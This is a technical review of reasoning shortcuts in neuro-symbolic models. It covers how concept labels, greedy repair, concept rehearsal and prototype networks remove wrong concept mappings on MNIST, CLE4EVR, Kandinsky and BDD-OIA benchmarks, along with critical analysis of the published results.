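In the puzzle, every symbol starts with a count of 4, so the procedure may pick the first one. The answer, 0, leaves (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). The counts are now 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the procedure next queries a middle symbol, which solves the puzzle. It doesn't make the useless query about the last symbol, because that symbol's count has fallen to 1.

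The procedure needs at most $k$ or $|\Delta|$ queries, whichever is smaller. While more than one solution remains, the chosen symbol has at least two possible meanings, so each answer deletes at least one shortcut. Once a symbol has a label, all remaining solutions agree on its meaning, so the procedure never queries it again.

The procedure's weakness is that it counts a symbol's meanings but ignores how many solutions share each one. Suppose 100 solutions remain. One symbol has the same meaning in 98 of them and a different meaning in each of the other two, while a second symbol splits the solutions 50 to 50. The procedure picks the first symbol because it has three meanings, although labelling it will probably eliminate only two solutions.

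*Greedy disambiguation*, which Takemura and colleagues describe in their supplement, counts how many solutions each possible label (a symbol paired with a value) would delete, and picks the label with the highest count. As written, the rule always picks a value that no remaining solution assigns, since that label would delete every solution. It works only if restricted to values that still occur. Even then, it favours the rarest meaning, which is the best choice only if that meaning is correct. Takemura and colleagues give no worst-case guarantee for it.

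For random queries, the supplement gives a rough estimate of $\frac{|N|}{|\Delta|}\, k \log_2 k$, where $|N|$ is the number of symbols. This comes to about 20 queries for the puzzle, which has only four symbols. A direct calculation gives an average of three, even if the learner can draw the same symbol repeatedly, because the first query covers one component and covering the other takes two more on average. Careful selection therefore saves one query here. It should save more when there are many components, or when most symbols are already unambiguous.

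### Why exact answers are hard to compute

These procedures need the full list of solutions. If a solver supplies only part of it, the bound on uncertainty sampling no longer holds, because the missing shortcuts may remain after every query. Takemura and colleagues prove three results that imply a complete list is unlikely for large tasks.

Checking that a task has no shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. A proposed shortcut can be verified quickly, so a single example proves that the task has shortcuts, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that there are none. To show how hard the problem is, Takemura and colleagues translate logical formulas into tasks. Each variable becomes a pair of symbols that mean "true" and "false" in one order or the other, so every solution corresponds to an assignment of truth values. The intended solution makes all variables true, and the rules accept any other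 solution only if its assignment satisfies the formula. An extra variable that must be false ensures that the all-true assignment never satisfies the formula. The shortcuts then correspond exactly to the satisfying assignments, so a fast test for shortcuts would also quickly determine whether a formula can be satisfied.

The same translation shows that counting shortcuts is *#P-complete*, which means that it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

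Finding the smallest repair is *NP-hard* if the labels come from a fixed library in which one item may label several symbols. The proof uses a task that has no rules and lets symbols share meanings. Every symbol then needs a label, and the annotator has to cover them all with as few items as possible, which is the standard NP-hard problem of set cover. If each item labels only one symbol, the same example is trivial because the annotator needs every item. The proof therefore applies most directly to annotations that label several symbols together, as dense annotations do. Some difficulty remains with single labels, because zero labels are enough exactly when the task has no shortcuts, and checking that is already hard.

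### Eight benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks from the benchmark suite of Bortolotti and colleagues. They wrote the rules in Answer Set Programming, a language for describing a problem so that a solver can list its solutions. The solver first confirms that the intended solution satisfies the rules, then excludes it and looks for others.

If the solver finds a shortcut, *greedy repair* correctly labels a symbol on which the shortcut differs from the intended solution, then runs the solver again. Each label breaks a symmetry because it contradicts the shortcut that prompted it. The procedure needs the intended solution as input, so it can plan the annotation in advance but can't discover what the symbols mean.

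The repair runs allowed symbols to share meanings:

| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts, shared meanings allowed | Shortcuts, all meanings different | Labels in greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
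| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The digit tasks need only one or two labels. If symbols may share meanings, MNIST-Half, for example, has two shortcuts, (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2), the same number that Takemura and Inoue report. Both get the symbols for 0 and 1 right and the other three wrong, so a single label on the symbol for 2, 3 or 4 rules out both shortcuts, while labels on 0 and 1 rule out neither.

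Greedy repair ended up labelling every symbol on both Kandinsky, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, and the driving task BDD-OIA, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels.

For the four tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues based these figures on a few examples they wrote by hand: two for Kandinsky, four for CLE4EVR and eight for each driving task. They also cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. The figures therefore don't show how much annotation the real data sets need. More examples can only remove solutions, so a full training set might leave far fewer shortcuts and need fewer labels. But the solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, so the hand-written examples may allow far more than that. An entry of "10,000 or more" is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for the real task.

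The solver needed only about half a second even with 21 symbols, but finding 10,000 shortcuts is easy when a task is full of them. Proving that none exist is harder, and before any labels were added, the solver had to do this only for tasks with four and five symbols.

### Repairs that should have succeeded

The two failures are puzzling, because the algorithm as stated can't fail in this way. In each round, the solver returns a shortcut that fits all the labels so far. The shortcut can therefore differ from the intended solution only on unlabelled symbols, so every round labels a new symbol. After at most 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, every symbol has a label and only the intended solution is left. Takemura and colleagues allowed 100 rounds. Their theorem guarantees only that the algorithm ends within $k$ rounds, a much weaker limit when $k$ is 10,000 or more.

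The paper attributes the failures on SDD-OIA to each label removing too few solutions per round, and connects this with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. But labelling all 21 symbols leaves only one solution, however few the earlier labels removed, and this repair is always available even when the smallest one is hard to find. For CLE4EVR, neither the paper nor its supplement gives a reason for the failures, although a version that chose labels at random succeeded in 80% of runs with about seven labels. The experiments must have departed from the stated algorithm or its assumptions, so the failures are not evidence that labels cannot remove these shortcuts.

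### Concepts with different kinds of values

All symbols in the puzzle take their meanings from the same four values, whereas a colour and a shape have no values in common. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) shows that this difference matters for the symmetry analysis. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as one rearrangement of one shared set of values, with as many values as symbols. As stated, this definition fits none of the four tasks without digits.

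In the default version of CLE4EVR, each image contains two objects, and each object has one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. Under the rule, the answer is yes if the objects match in colour, shape and material, and no otherwise. Xu looks at the combinations of concept values that lead to the same answer, as in the sets $S_0$ and $S_1$ for parity. Leaving out size, which the rule ignores, there are $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ matching combinations. The rule treats all colours alike, all shapes alike and all materials alike, so symmetries should connect all twelve.

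Xu gives every position its own rearrangement, and all twelve combinations turn out to be related. One could instead force the shared definition onto this task by numbering the values of each attribute from 0 and treating equal numbers as the same value. Only one symmetry apart from the identity would then remain. It groups the twelve combinations into six pairs, so 60 of the 66 possible pairs (90.91%) would appear unrelated. The result would also depend on the order in which a configuration file lists the shapes.

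Xu does not dispute the 5,759 shortcuts in the table above, but notes that the count assumes eight shared values, while the task has ten values of four kinds. Takemura and colleagues don't specify how they converted the task's values into the eight shared ones, so the count can't be treated as a property of the benchmark.

An intermediate definition uses one rearrangement for all colours, one for all shapes and so on. It suits a network shared by both objects, whereas one rearrangement per position suits separate networks, as with the shared and separate maps for parity.

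For yes-or-no concepts, where each value symmetry flips a fixed set of concepts, Xu shows that these symmetries connect all the combinations behind an answer exactly when there are as many symmetries as combinations. Parity of three bits meets this condition, since four combinations have parity 0 and there are four symmetries, one that flips nothing and three that each flip a pair of bits. The car's rule does not meet it. Three combinations of red light and pedestrian lead to stop, and a flip would have to pair them up, which is impossible with an odd number, so the identity is the only value symmetry. The rule still allows 26 shortcuts. One of them, swapping red light and pedestrian, is a symmetry only in the wider sense that includes exchanging whole concepts. A task whose only value symmetry is the identity can therefore still need many labels.

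### Concepts that the answer never depends on

In Xu's analysis of BDD-OIA, only 20 of the 21 concepts are free. The remaining one, "road clear", is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle, so a designer can compute it from those four and doesn't need to label it.

The concept "follow" poses the opposite problem. Under the rules, the car may move forward if the light is green, if it can follow the traffic ahead or if the road is clear, provided that nothing requires it to stop. But whenever nothing requires a stop, the road is clear, so changing "follow" never affects any of the four actions. A network can therefore invert "follow" on every image and still choose every action correctly. More images with task labels will never reveal the mistake, and neither will labels on the other 20 concepts if the extractor predicts each concept separately. Annotators have to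 label "follow" itself, or the designer should drop it.

Flipping "follow" is the only value symmetry of these rules apart from the identity. But 812,250 combinations of the 20 concepts lead to the action "stop" without a turn, so value symmetries explain almost none of the ambiguity in this task.

The rules mention "follow" by name, so a quick look at them doesn't reveal that the concept is irrelevant. Xu shows that detecting irrelevant concepts is coNP-complete in general. In the rule "$x$ and $F$", where $F$ is a logical formula, $x$ is irrelevant exactly when nothing satisfies $F$. The problem is just as hard even if we already know that every other concept matters. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, however, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations, as Xu did.

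### Where trained networks hide their mistakes

Rules permit many mistakes that networks never make. Xu trained models on two-digit arithmetic tasks, using ten random starts for each task, and looked for cases where the model got the answer right but the digits wrong. There were 94 such cases among 40,000 evaluations, and all of them involved multiplication by 0, where a model can misread the other digit and still get the right answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the hidden mistakes occurred in products with 7 instead. For twelve other answers, the rules also allowed mistakes that the architecture could have made, but none occurred.

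Most of these hidden mistakes can be explained without a special tendency to learn shortcuts. Independent misreadings at each model's own error rates would produce 6.2 of them per random start, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed. For an annotator, where the mistakes occur matters more than what causes them. In a product such as $0 \times 6$, the task label carries no information about the 6, so a concept label on that digit adds the most information.

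## Even and odd digits: when a few labels fail in training

According to the count, two labelled digits are enough to remove every shortcut from the MNIST-EvenOdd task. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks with labels on such a pair, but two of their three architectures still misread almost every digit, including the labelled ones.

The task is a reduced version of digit addition. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task label is the sum of the two digits. Only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits occur in the 6,720 training examples: 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9, each in both orders. An even digit never appears with an odd one. The same small network processes both images, and this sharing would remove every shortcut if all 100 pairs occurred in training.

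### The readings that fit all sixteen pairs

The even digits appear in four equations with five unknowns, so one choice settles the rest. If the network reads 6 as $t$, it must read 0 as $6-t$, 4 as $10-t$, 8 as $t+2$ and 2 as $8-t$. All of these must lie between 0 and 9, which leaves the values 1 to 6 for $t$. The odd digits also have six possible readings:

| Readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
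|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 (intended) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (intended) |
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

Any entry on the left can go with any entry on the right, so 36 maps fit the task labels and 35 of them are shortcuts, the same number that Takemura and colleagues' solver found. The appendix of the 2023 paper gives $7 \times 7 = 49$, and both *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) repeat that figure. The appendix rules out reading 8 as 3, although this fits all four even sums (last row). Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that networks often learn this reading. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and once the network reads it as 9, the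 sums determine how it reads the other four even digits.

Together, the two entries in the last row swap the even and odd digits by adding 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracting 5 from the rest. Each training pair has one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or more, so its sum stays the same. On the 84 pairs that never occurred in training, this shortcut gets 50 sums wrong. For instance, it maps 0+2 to 5+7.

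Every wrong entry in the table gets all five of its digits wrong, so labelling any one digit settles all the digits of the same parity. Marconato and colleagues labelled 4 and 9, and noted that this should in principle be enough. Adding 0+1=1 to the training examples would work just as well, because only the intended readings would then fit.

### What the networks learned

The experiment covered DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, with ten runs for each setting. Some runs combined the labels with one or two further terms in the loss. An entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often, and a reconstruction term, as in the parity example, discourages it from merging digits. The table gives the average F1 score for the sums (task) and for the digits (concepts), both on test images:

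| Added to the task loss | DeepProbLog: task | Concepts | Semantic Loss: task | Concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: task | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Labels, reconstruction | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Labels, entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy, reconstruction | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

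On their own, the labels did not help DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. Combined with the entropy term, they worked very well for both, but the Semantic Loss never scored above 61.5. These differences barely show in the task scores. For Logic Tensor Networks, the task score differs by only 0.1 points between getting nearly every digit wrong and getting nearly every digit right.

Marconato and colleagues don't state how many images of 4 and 9 had labels. They searched over concept-loss weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, but their final weight for Logic Tensor Networks was 0.01, well below that range. The final weights for the other two architectures are only in the published code.

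### Two ways of missing the optimum

These results don't contradict the count, which covers only optima. If a network reads every 4 and every 9 correctly and all its readings add up to the right sums, it must read the other eight digits correctly too. A network that fails has therefore violated either the labels or the rules, so it cannot have reached an optimum of the combined loss.

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks predicted digits that contradicted the labels. For each architecture, the 2023 paper shows a confusion matrix of true and predicted digits from the run with the best task score. With labels alone, the DeepProbLog network misread both 4 and 9. The Logic Tensor Networks run fitted the sums but not the labels, using only three digits for all ten, as in the third or fourth row of the table of readings.

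The network shown in the confusion matrix, trained with the Semantic Loss, classified 4 and 9 correctly but misclassified other digits. A network that got only those two digits right, and never predicted them for any other digit, would have a concept F1 of 20, close to the reported 21.5. If a network classifies a 4 correctly and a 6 incorrectly, the two predicted digits cannot add up to 10. The predicted digits must therefore contradict the rule on some training pairs, even though the network's answers are almost always right.

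### Which explanations hold up

For the Semantic Loss, this is possible because the top layer is a separate neural network, with 50 hidden units, that computes the sum from the extractor's raw scores for all ten possible digits in both images. These scores can distinguish a 6 from an 8 even if neither digit has the highest score. The design and the results therefore show that correct answers don't require correct digits. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the same flexibility is why the added terms helped so little. That is plausible but untested, since they ran no version with a more rigid top layer.

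Bortolotti and colleagues later found a similar result on MNMath, a task about whether arithmetic formulas hold for handwritten digits. They gave labels for 0, 5 and 9 to a concept bottleneck model, which learns the step from concepts to answers instead of using fixed rules. Its concept scores remained low. Without a fixed rule, the labels for three digits do not help the model identify the other seven.

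Marconato and colleagues chose the settings first by task F1 on validation data and only then by the loss of the added term. For Logic Tensor Networks, they report that the labels interfered with the original training objective, which is why the weight ended up at 0.01. The resulting network ignored its labels. We can only infer that the small weight caused this, because the paper reports no scores for a larger one. Tuning on the task is a weaker explanation for DeepProbLog, because the combinations of settings that gave better concepts also had better task scores.

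**A concept loss that the sums outweigh.** Suppose a DeepProbLog network has settled on the fourth row of the table of readings, so that it reads 4 as 7, 6 as 3 and 8 as 5. If it corrects only the 4, it gets 4+6 and 4+8 wrong, which is a quarter of the training pairs. Correcting only the 9 costs another quarter. Let $s$ be the share of 4s with a label and $w$ the weight of the concept loss, with both losses summed over the training set. If the network moves probability $p$ from 7 to 4 and leaves the other digits alone, each pair with a 4 costs $-\log(1-p)$ and each labelled 4 costs $-w\log p$. The total is smallest at

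$$p = \frac{ws}{1+ws}.$$

With $w = 1$ and one in ten 4s labelled, $p$ is only 9%, so the network still reads 4 as 7. The largest weight in the search, 10, would raise $p$ only to one half. Until $p$ passes one half, training on the sums also keeps the network's readings of 6 and 8 unchanged, because changing either makes the correct answers less likely.

So the labels can fail to steer training to the intended solution, even though that solution has the lowest loss overall. The calculation assumes that the network treats all 4s alike. A flexible network might instead memorise the labelled images and go on misreading the rest. It is impossible to tell whether either happened without knowing the number of labelled images and DeepProbLog's final weight.

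The calculation starts from a network that has already chosen a shortcut. Only two of the 36 maps use just three digits, yet the confusion matrices for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks trained without labels both show three-digit shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues observed a similar preference for merging concepts on a task of judging whether the sum of two digits is even, and took it as a hint that networks favour simple maps. If a network settles on a simple map early, it has to abandon that map later to fit the labels. But the 2023 paper contains no learning curves and no runs that train on the labels first, so this account of the timing is conjecture.

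The entropy term may help because it favours the intended map and the exchange of even and odd digits. If all 16 pairs are equally common, these two maps reach 98% of the maximum entropy, more than any other map, while the two three-digit maps reach less than half. The labels are then needed mainly to distinguish between the two favoured maps, which is much easier than moving a network away from a three-digit map. This can't be the full explanation, because reconstruction also favours those two maps in theory, yet adding it to the labels hardly helped DeepProbLog and did nothing for Logic Tensor Networks. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because Marconato and colleagues kept the individual weights for the combined runs and searched for a new overall strength.

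DeepProbLog's 88.0 with labels and entropy reflects an ordinary training error rather than a shortcut, and better training could repair it. A shortcut on this task gets at least five digits wrong, so its concept F1 can't exceed 50. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 6.3, too small for a mixture of perfect runs and shortcuts. In the confusion matrix for this setting, the network misreads only the 7, which makes it wrong on 3+7 as well.

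Marconato and colleagues tried only 4 and 9, so it is unclear whether two other digits would have worked better. In theory, any even digit and any odd digit will do, but some digits appear in more sums than others. A 4 occurs in four of the 16 pairs and a 0 in only two, so correcting the 0 alone would disturb fewer sums. It would also push the model less towards correcting the other digits. Later work on the task doesn't settle the question, because it changes the extractor as well as the labels. For example, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* changes the extractor and uses one labelled image for each of the ten digits.

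### Keeping concepts when the task changes

Labels can also work at first but lose their effect later. This happens in *continual learning*, where a model learns several tasks in sequence and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, the earlier of the two 2023 papers, tested a remedy called COOL (concept-level continual learning). A small share of the examples in each task has dense annotations, which enter the loss as usual. COOL uses *concept rehearsal* to try to preserve the resulting concepts.

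For each stored example, COOL keeps the concept probabilities $\tilde q$ that the model predicted at the time, along with the input $x$ and the task label $y$. While the model trains on a new task, every replayed example adds

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(C \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\bigr) - \mu \log p(y \mid x)$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The first term grows as the new concept probabilities move away from the stored ones, and the second keeps the old answers correct. Ordinary replay methods have only something like the second term. They protect the answers, and a shortcut can give the same answers.

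Marconato and colleagues also prove a bound that motivates the method. The average loss over all tasks is at most a weighted sum of the loss on the current task and the old model's loss on earlier tasks, plus a constant times the total change in the concept probabilities. If the old model did well and its concepts barely change, the new model still does well on the old tasks. However, the bound concerns only the answers, and rehearsal preserves the old concepts even if they were a shortcut.

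The first test, MNAdd-Shortcut, is closely related to MNIST-EvenOdd. Its first task contains the same four even sums, and its second contains all sums of two odd digits. The second task determines the odd digits (1+1=2, for example, allows only one reading of 1), so only the even digits remain ambiguous. The second test is a version of CLE4EVR with five tasks, in which the model has to classify whether two objects match in colour and in shape. Each task introduces two new colours and two new shapes, so a model can use the same two colour names in every task and still give the right answers.

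The table compares COOL with DER++, a replay method that stores the task labels and the old model's scores for the answers. Both methods used DeepProbLog and the same share of annotated examples. "Task" and "concepts" are accuracies over all tasks, measured after training on the last one, and "new" is answer accuracy on combinations that never occurred in training.

| Test and share annotated | DER++: task | Concepts | New | COOL: task | Concepts | New |
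|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut, 0% | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, 1% | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, 10% | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| CLE4EVR, 0% | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| CLE4EVR, 1% | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| CLE4EVR, 10% | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

One per cent is about 30 annotated examples per task in MNAdd-Shortcut and 12 in CLE4EVR. Using ten times as many raises COOL's concept accuracy by only two or three points. The extra labels make practically no difference to DER++'s concepts, so the number of labels matters far less here than what happens to the concepts after labelling.

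The concept scores of DER++ also show where the labels stop working. On MNAdd-Shortcut it scores about 49%, as a network would if it read the odd digits correctly and all the even ones wrongly. Every shortcut for the even digits misreads all of them. On CLE4EVR it scores about 20%, as a network would if only the last of the five tasks still had correct concepts. This fits the paper's explanation that the model learns good concepts in one task and corrupts them during the next. The replayed sums allow this because they fit all six readings of the even digits. The pull towards reading 4 as 9 can also become stronger once the 9s arrive.

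Without any annotations, COOL does no better on concepts than DER++, since there are no correct concepts to preserve. The result for new combinations on CLE4EVR needs some caution. The objects differ in both colour and shape in all 300 of those images, so a model that always answered "different" would get every one right. The concept accuracy of 85.9% is better evidence.

On MNAdd-Shortcut, DER++ has a higher task accuracy than COOL whenever there are concept labels, although its concepts are much worse. Anyone who compared the methods by task accuracy alone would therefore choose the wrong one. The paper's own tuning had the same weakness, because the weight of the concept labels was chosen by the task accuracy of another replay method.

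A third test in the paper, MNAdd-Seq, has no shortcuts. It splits digit addition into nine tasks, each with two possible sums. DeepProbLog with COOL reached a concept accuracy of 84.5% without any concept labels. A concept bottleneck model with COOL and annotations on 10% of the examples reached 78.1%, and its task accuracy was 38.0%, compared with 71.9% for DeepProbLog. When the rules and the data already determine the concepts, fixed rules can improve accuracy more than several hundred annotations per task.

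## One labelled image per concept: prototype-based models

On the task with even and odd digits, DeepProbLog could still misread its labelled digits, probably because the loss on the sums outweighed the concept loss. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia make the labels part of the classifier instead of using them in a separate penalty. Their network recognises a digit by comparing it with labelled examples. With this network and one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on the same task rose from 4 to 96.

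### From labelled images to prototypes

The method has five steps:

1. Annotators label a few images for each concept value, for instance one image of each digit. These images are the *support set*.
2. A neural network turns each image $x$ into an *embedding* $f(x)$, a list of numbers (64 of them in the digit experiments).
3. For each value $c$, the method averages the embeddings of the labelled images. The average is the *prototype* $m_c$. If there is only one labelled image, its embedding is the prototype.
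4. The network classifies a new image by its squared distance to each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

5. Training combines two losses. One is low if the network assigns labelled images to the right prototypes. The other is the usual task loss of DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks on the images without concept labels. The prototypes move as the network changes, so the method keeps recomputing them.

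An image at squared distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes gets probabilities of 88% and 12%. The sum in the formula covers only mutually exclusive values, so shape and colour, for example, have separate networks and prototypes.

Training with the rules can correct an image that the network first misclassifies. Suppose an example shows a 4 and a 6, with the answer 10. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 for 9 and 0.3 for 4, and the second a probability of 0.7 for 6 and 0.01 for 1. The pair 4+6 has probability 0.21 and the pair 9+1 only 0.006, so training on the sum moves the first image towards the prototype of 4. This works because the network already classifies the second image correctly, which an ordinary classifier can't do reliably at the start of training.

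Andolfi and Giunchiglia also derive how the task loss $L$ moves an embedding $z$. With $p_c$ for the probability of value $c$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z L = 2\sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_c}\, p_c \Bigl(m_c - \sum_{c'} p_{c'} m_{c'}\Bigr).$$

The factor $p_c$ gives nearby prototypes the most influence. The last layer of an ordinary softmax classifier has the same gradient, apart from the factor 2, with weight vectors in place of prototypes, although the paper presents this as something that standard networks lack. The difference is that an ordinary network can learn any weight vector for the output "4", including one that responds to 7s, whereas a prototype for 4 is always the embedding of a labelled 4. If there is just one such image, its distance to its own prototype is zero, so the network can't confuse it with another digit unless two prototypes coincide, though it can still misread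 every other 4.

### The theorem and its assumption

Whether the other 4s are classified like the labelled one depends on an assumption about the embeddings. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count the remaining shortcuts under three conditions. The first two, familiar from the parity example, are that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. The third is *clusterability*, which means that all images of a concept value have the same nearest prototype and different values have different nearest prototypes, although the nearest prototype may belong to the wrong value.

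Let $H_i$ be the set of values of concept $i$ that have at least one labelled image. The number of optimal maps is then the number of maps $\alpha$ in $\mathcal{A}$ for which, for every $g$ in the support,

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_i(g) = g_i \ \text{ whenever } g_i \in H_i.$$

(The printed formula has "and" in place of "whenever". Taken literally, it would require a concept to equal all its labelled values at once, and the count would be zero.)

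Labelling every occurrence of the values in $H_i$ would also give the second condition. Because of clusterability, one labelled image can replace all those labels. The labelled 4 lies at the prototype of 4, and all other 4s share its nearest prototype, so the network classifies them all as 4. Labelling one image therefore has the same effect as answering a label query, which fixes the meaning of an output on every input.

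Clusterability is a strong assumption. If every value has a label, clusterability and the labels together rule out every map except the identity, whatever the rules are. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such clusters.

### Two ways of writing a 1

A small example shows what can happen without them. Every training example pairs a 1 with a 7, both by the same writer, and the answer is always 8. Writer A draws the 1 as a plain stroke. Writer B adds a long upstroke, which makes the 1 look like A's 7. Annotators label one 1 and one 7, both by writer A. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the embedding be a single number:

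| Images | Embedding | Squared distance to prototype of 1 | Squared distance to prototype of 7 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 1s | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| A's 7s | 4 | 16 | 0 | 7 |
| B's 1s | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| B's 7s | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The network classifies both labelled images correctly. It misreads every one of B's digits, with 99.97% confidence in each, but still gets every sum right because it reads B's pairs as 7+1. If a test example combines a 1 by each writer, the network outputs 8 instead of 2.

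The rules can even help create this shortcut. If the network starts by reading both of B's digits as 7, the sum is 14, and training can correct it by changing how the network reads either digit. Changing the reading of the actual 7 is wrong, but it corrects the sum just as well.

Adding a second labelled 1, from writer B, moves the prototype to 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. B's 1s are initially still closer to the 7 at position 4 than to this prototype. But the loss on the labelled images is now large, so training tends to pull the two kinds of 1 together.

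### What the ten labels contribute

For MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one randomly chosen image of each digit and used only the sums as labels for the 6,720 training pairs. They repeated each experiment ten times.

The 4 in "from 4 to 96" belongs to a model without any concept labels, so it says little about prototypes as such. More useful are the baselines that received the same ten images, together with more than 150 altered copies (rotated, shifted and so on). These are the concept F1 scores:

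| Use of the ten labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Concept loss | 15 | 45 | 37 |
| Pretraining | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Pretraining, then concept loss | 81 | 71 | 64 |
| Pretraining again before every epoch | 81 | 94 | 19 |
| Prototypes, no altered copies | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Prototypes score higher than the best alternative use of the same labels, by 15 points for DeepProbLog, 4 for the Semantic Loss and 31 for Logic Tensor Networks. Their results also vary much less between runs. DeepProbLog averages 81 with pretraining and concept loss, but with a standard deviation of 26, compared with 4 for prototypes. The larger deviation suggests that some runs found the right digits while others learned a shortcut.

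Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that the gains come from their architecture and not from the labels. The table supports this only in part, because the prototype models also use a different convolutional network from the baselines. The experiments also don't include a network trained on the ten images alone, without the sums, so it is hard to tell how much the rules add. Abductive learning, which uses the rules to guess concept values and then trains the network on the guesses, also did well without prototypes, reaching 93 with an ordinary extractor and the same labels.

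Which digits have labels seems to matter more than how many images do. The paper repeats the earlier experiment with labels on 4 and 9, but labels every image of those digits, about 3,360 if the 16 kinds of pair are equally common. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was still only 1 without an entropy term, but rose to 96 with one, the same score that prototypes achieved with ten labels.

Another experiment varied the share of unlabelled pairs from 10% to 100%. The prototype models improved steadily with more data, while ordinary extractors with the ten labels gave erratic results. This would be expected if the sums can outweigh a concept loss but can't detach a prototype from its labelled image.

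### Coloured shapes

In the second task, Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether three images, each containing three objects, share a pattern of shapes or colours. The support set has nine labelled objects, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours, and an object detector cuts the objects out of the images. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 25 to 94.

Here the labels account for nearly all of the gain. An ordinary extractor allowed to use separate networks for shape and colour reached 91 after pretraining on the same nine objects and their altered copies, but only 58 with one network for both. Separating the two properties therefore contributed far more than the prototypes did.

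Prototypes improved the answers more, raising task F1 from 80 to 99. An F1 of 99 is surprisingly high for a concept accuracy of 94%. If the concept errors were independent, all nine objects would be right in at most 57% of examples, and many answers should be wrong. The remaining concept errors probably leave the answer unchanged, as errors from a reasoning shortcut do.

### Driving scenes

The same method did much less for BDD-OIA. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave 126 of the 16,080 training frames a label for each of the 21 concepts, 2,646 labels in all, and tested only DeepProbLog:

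| Use of the 126 frames | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 82% | 77% |
| Pretraining | 5 | 85% | 71% |
| Concept loss | 11 | 51% | 76% |
| Prototypes | 16 | 35% | 63% |

*Concept collapse* is the share of possible concept outputs that the network never produces. Prototypes clearly reduced it, but the concept score was still very poor at 16, and performance on the actions got worse. The increase in concept score from 8 to 16 is also uncertain, because with standard deviations of 13 and 15 and ten runs each, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 6.

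Each concept has its own extractor, which is why the paper calls the model disentangled. But all 21 driving networks receive features of the whole frame, so the network for red lights can still respond to pedestrians. Examples of a driving concept are also less likely to form clusters, partly because annotators marked some pedestrians only if they were the reason for stopping.

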